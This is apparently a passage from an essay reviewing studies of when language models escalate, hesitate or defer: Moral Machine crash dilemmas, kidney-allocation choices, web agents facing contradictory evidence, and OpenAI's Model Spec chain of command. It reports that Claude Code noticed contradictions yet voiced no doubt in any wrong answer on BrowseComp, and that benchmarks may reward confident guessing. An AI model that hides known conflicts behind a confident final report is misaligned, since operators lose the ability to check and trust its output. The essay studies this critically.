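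### Dilemmas about who should die

The moral dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a driverless car should save in a crash. In a typical case, two elderly pedestrians will die if the car keeps going and three passengers will die if it swerves. As in the truck case, the facts are complete, but far more is at stake. Content filters blocked the two OpenAI models, leaving six models.

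| | Accuracy at which it switches to acting on everyday tasks | Accuracy on the dilemmas, with a hint | Escalated, with a hint | Escalated, without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 61.2% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 70.4% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 70.2% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 65.8% | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | 67.5% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
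| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | 65.1% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognise such decisions as inherently uncertain, because no answer is objectively correct. The hint's small effect seems to support this.

But the first two columns suggest a simpler explanation. Five of the six models were less accurate on the dilemmas than their usual switching point, the accuracy at which they start to act on everyday tasks. They would probably have escalated most hotel bookings too at that accuracy. Only Qwen3.5-9B, at 61% accuracy, was above its switching point of 56%. It escalated 68% of the dilemmas, when its usual behaviour suggests a little under half. The small effect of the hint is also unsurprising. A hint that reports 60% or 70% accuracy gives a cautious model no reason to act, and a model that already escalates every case can't escalate more.

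The models may also have escalated because of the topic. People put off decisions that seem important, and a language model may have learned to defer on any question about who should die. If so, we couldn't infer from a high escalation rate for crashes how the same model handles a value conflict that looks harmless, like the one behind the truck.

The scoring adds another complication, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched what a particular respondent in the United States had chosen. The model was therefore predicting a fact about a person, even though that person was making a value judgement. It could have no doubt about its own ranking of the two groups and still escalate because it couldn't tell how the respondent had ranked them.

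The study has no matching cases in which the same people are in danger but the car can't see how many there are. The high rates could therefore come from recognising a value conflict, from ordinary caution about low accuracy, or from avoiding the subject of death.

### Models that seldom hesitate over kidneys

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a study of kidney allocation. They gave language models the kind of question that McElfresh and colleagues had put to people. They tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Google's Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models.

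In the main experiment, each model answered 14 questions 60 times. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking but not on the number of dependents. Each model also answered far more consistently than a group of people does. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority on a given question, while the figure for the models in that comparison ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

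When the researchers added a coin flip as a third option, people used it on nearly all the questions, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin flip with other ways to avoid choosing: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected how Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash responded, but the models still rarely chose any of these options.

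The last of the four options gives a missing fact as the reason, while the others describe how the patients compare. This is close to the distinction between the shape and the truck, but the experiment varies only the reason the model can give. The patients and the available facts stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether a model would ask for more information when some really was missing.

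Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It escalated nearly every crash decision but seldom declined to choose between patients. Both kinds of question concern life and death, so the topic alone can't explain the difference. In the crash study, the model could pass the decision to a human, while in the patient study it could only leave the choice to chance or say that it wouldn't choose. The crash study also made the model commit to a prediction before asking whether to act on it. A model's apparent humility about values may depend heavily on the options a question gives it for not deciding.

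Some models may also have hesitated so little because they had no conflict to resolve. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues paired eight patient profiles in all 28 possible combinations. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People also generally put age first, but would choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health problem.

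A model that always puts one feature first has a ranking, like a car with a complete rulebook, so it faces no value conflict under the definition used for the truck. But no hospital or patient chose that ranking, and nobody can tell this from the model's confidence. A rule that escalates only when the model's confidence is low would miss all these cases.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four small open models to express indecision, using 3,960 decisions from the 132 people in the earlier study who had the option to flip a coin. None of the models had expressed indecision before training, but afterwards they often did. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66% of people's answers correctly, up from 45%.

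The language models often flipped a coin in different cases than people did. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these mismatches may have been unavoidable, because two people can react differently to the same pair of patients, and the prompts described only the patients, not the person deciding. A simple neural network trained on the same data did only slightly better than the best language model, predicting about 67% of the answers. Still, an operator can't assume that a model that has learned to say "I can't decide" will say it in the right cases.

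### Agents that notice a contradiction and don't report it

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied hesitation about facts. Their agents answered questions by searching the web and running programs, and the researchers gave each agent three scores:

- *Identify* measures how well the agent recognised contradictions while it worked, with a penalty for false alarms.
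- *Solve* is the share of recognised contradictions that the agent followed up with a new search or calculation before finishing properly. The follow-up didn't have to succeed.
- *Escalate* is the share of wrong answers in which the agent's final message admitted some uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the OpenHands agent with a GPT-5 model, Nvidia's Nemotron-ToolOrchestra, and Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5. Newer models are available for some of these, including Claude Sonnet 5, which the team used to check the scoring.

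In the simplest test, the agents read two passages that gave different answers to the same question. Every configuration tested was more than 30 percentage points less accurate than when the passages agreed. In the harder tests, the agents worked on long research problems about which their underlying model was confident but wrong. The table shows results for two agents on two of these problem sets.

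| | Accuracy | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 55.2% | 90.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron, BrowseComp | 8.3% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 8.3% | 33.7% | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| Nemotron, MoNaCo | 30.2% | 37.8% | 8.0% | 38.8% |

On BrowseComp, Claude Code was very good at detecting contradictions, but it did not flag any doubt to the user in any of its roughly 50 wrong answers. An operator who read only the final message would have had no reason to check them. This is like a driverless car logging conflicting readings from two sensors about the oncoming lane, then reporting that the lane is empty.

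Sun and colleagues found that more accurate agents tended to escalate less, though the table shows an exception on MoNaCo, where Claude Code was both less accurate than Nemotron and less likely to admit doubt. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary benchmarks may discourage agents from admitting uncertainty, because doing so earns no credit while a confident guess sometimes does.

They then added a short instruction for the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the Escalate score rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for the GPT-5 agent and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code, so these agents could evidently express doubt when asked. The GPT-5 agent's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

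That improvement may be smaller than it looks. Escalate counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to everything it wrote would score 100%. An operator would also need to know how often the instruction led agents to add warnings to correct answers, since each needless warning uses up someone's attention.

The Identify score has a weakness in the harder tests too. Sun and colleagues labelled a problem as a conflict if the model held a false belief about the answer before it started. An agent lost marks even if it never came across evidence against that belief and so had no contradiction to notice. The scoring was also approximate. An AI judge assigned the labels, and it agreed with the majority of three human readers on 70% of the Identify cases and 72% of the Escalate cases they checked.

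These contradictions all concerned facts and had a correct answer, so they don't show whether agents are equally quiet about conflicts between goals. An agent that notices a conflict between speed and legality in its instructions might also pick one and mention only the result.

### What OpenAI's written rules ask for

Developers also try to shape this behaviour with written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should act. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) warns that an assistant may misunderstand its task. If a user asks it to "clean up my desktop", for example, it might delete all the files. OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

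This is close to a value-of-information test. If the user might have meant either "sort" or "delete", their answer to a clarifying question changes what the assistant should do, and deleted files may be hard to recover. As with the passenger who asked for "the entrance", the assistant lacks a fact about the user, so the user is the right person to ask.

Conflicting instructions are treated differently. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* acknowledges that the company's objectives can conflict and explains that the Model Spec handles this with a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models should follow this chain even when some people disagree with the result. If models instead chose which instructions to obey based on the company's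 view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

That reasoning relies on authority, not on who has better moral judgement. It works well when the conflicting goals come from different people. If a passenger tells the car to hurry and the operator has forbidden it to cross solid lines, the car follows the operator and waits. But the chain of authority ranks people and organisations, not goals, so two instructions from the operator have the same rank. If the operator has told the car both to keep off the line and not to obstruct traffic, and it can't do both, it needs a further rule or a ruling from the operator.

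Written rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. The agents that didn't report contradictions came from companies that would presumably want to know about them.

### Changing only the reason for hesitating

None of these experiments varied only the source of hesitation. The Moral Machine cases differ from hotel bookings in topic, stakes and accuracy as well as in whether values conflict. The kidney questions always supplied the facts, and the contradictory passages were always about facts.

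A fairer test could use a single pair of kidney patients in two versions.

| | Missing fact | Conflicting values |
|---|---|---|
| What the file shows | The patients are alike except in age, but the file doesn't show who is younger | Patient A is younger, and Patient B has more dependents |
| What people think | Everyone would choose the younger patient | 65% would choose Patient A |
| What the hint says | There is a 65% chance that Patient A is younger | There is a 65% chance that a given person would choose Patient A |
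| The useful request | Look up the dates of birth | Ask the body that sets the allocation policy |

The topic, the stakes and the stated 65% are the same in both versions. If a model escalates equally often in each, it is probably responding to the 65%. If it escalates more often in the second, it may have recognised that the disagreement there is about values. The experimenter could check this by letting the model choose between looking up the record and consulting the policy body. A model that chooses the same option in both versions hasn't separated the two problems, regardless of how often it escalates.

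With 250 answers per version, as in most of the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a difference between 70% and 85% would be about four times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The test would still need many different pairs of patients, because a model might react to something peculiar about one pair. Asking human remote assistants the same questions would show whether they make the distinction that an escalation policy requires.
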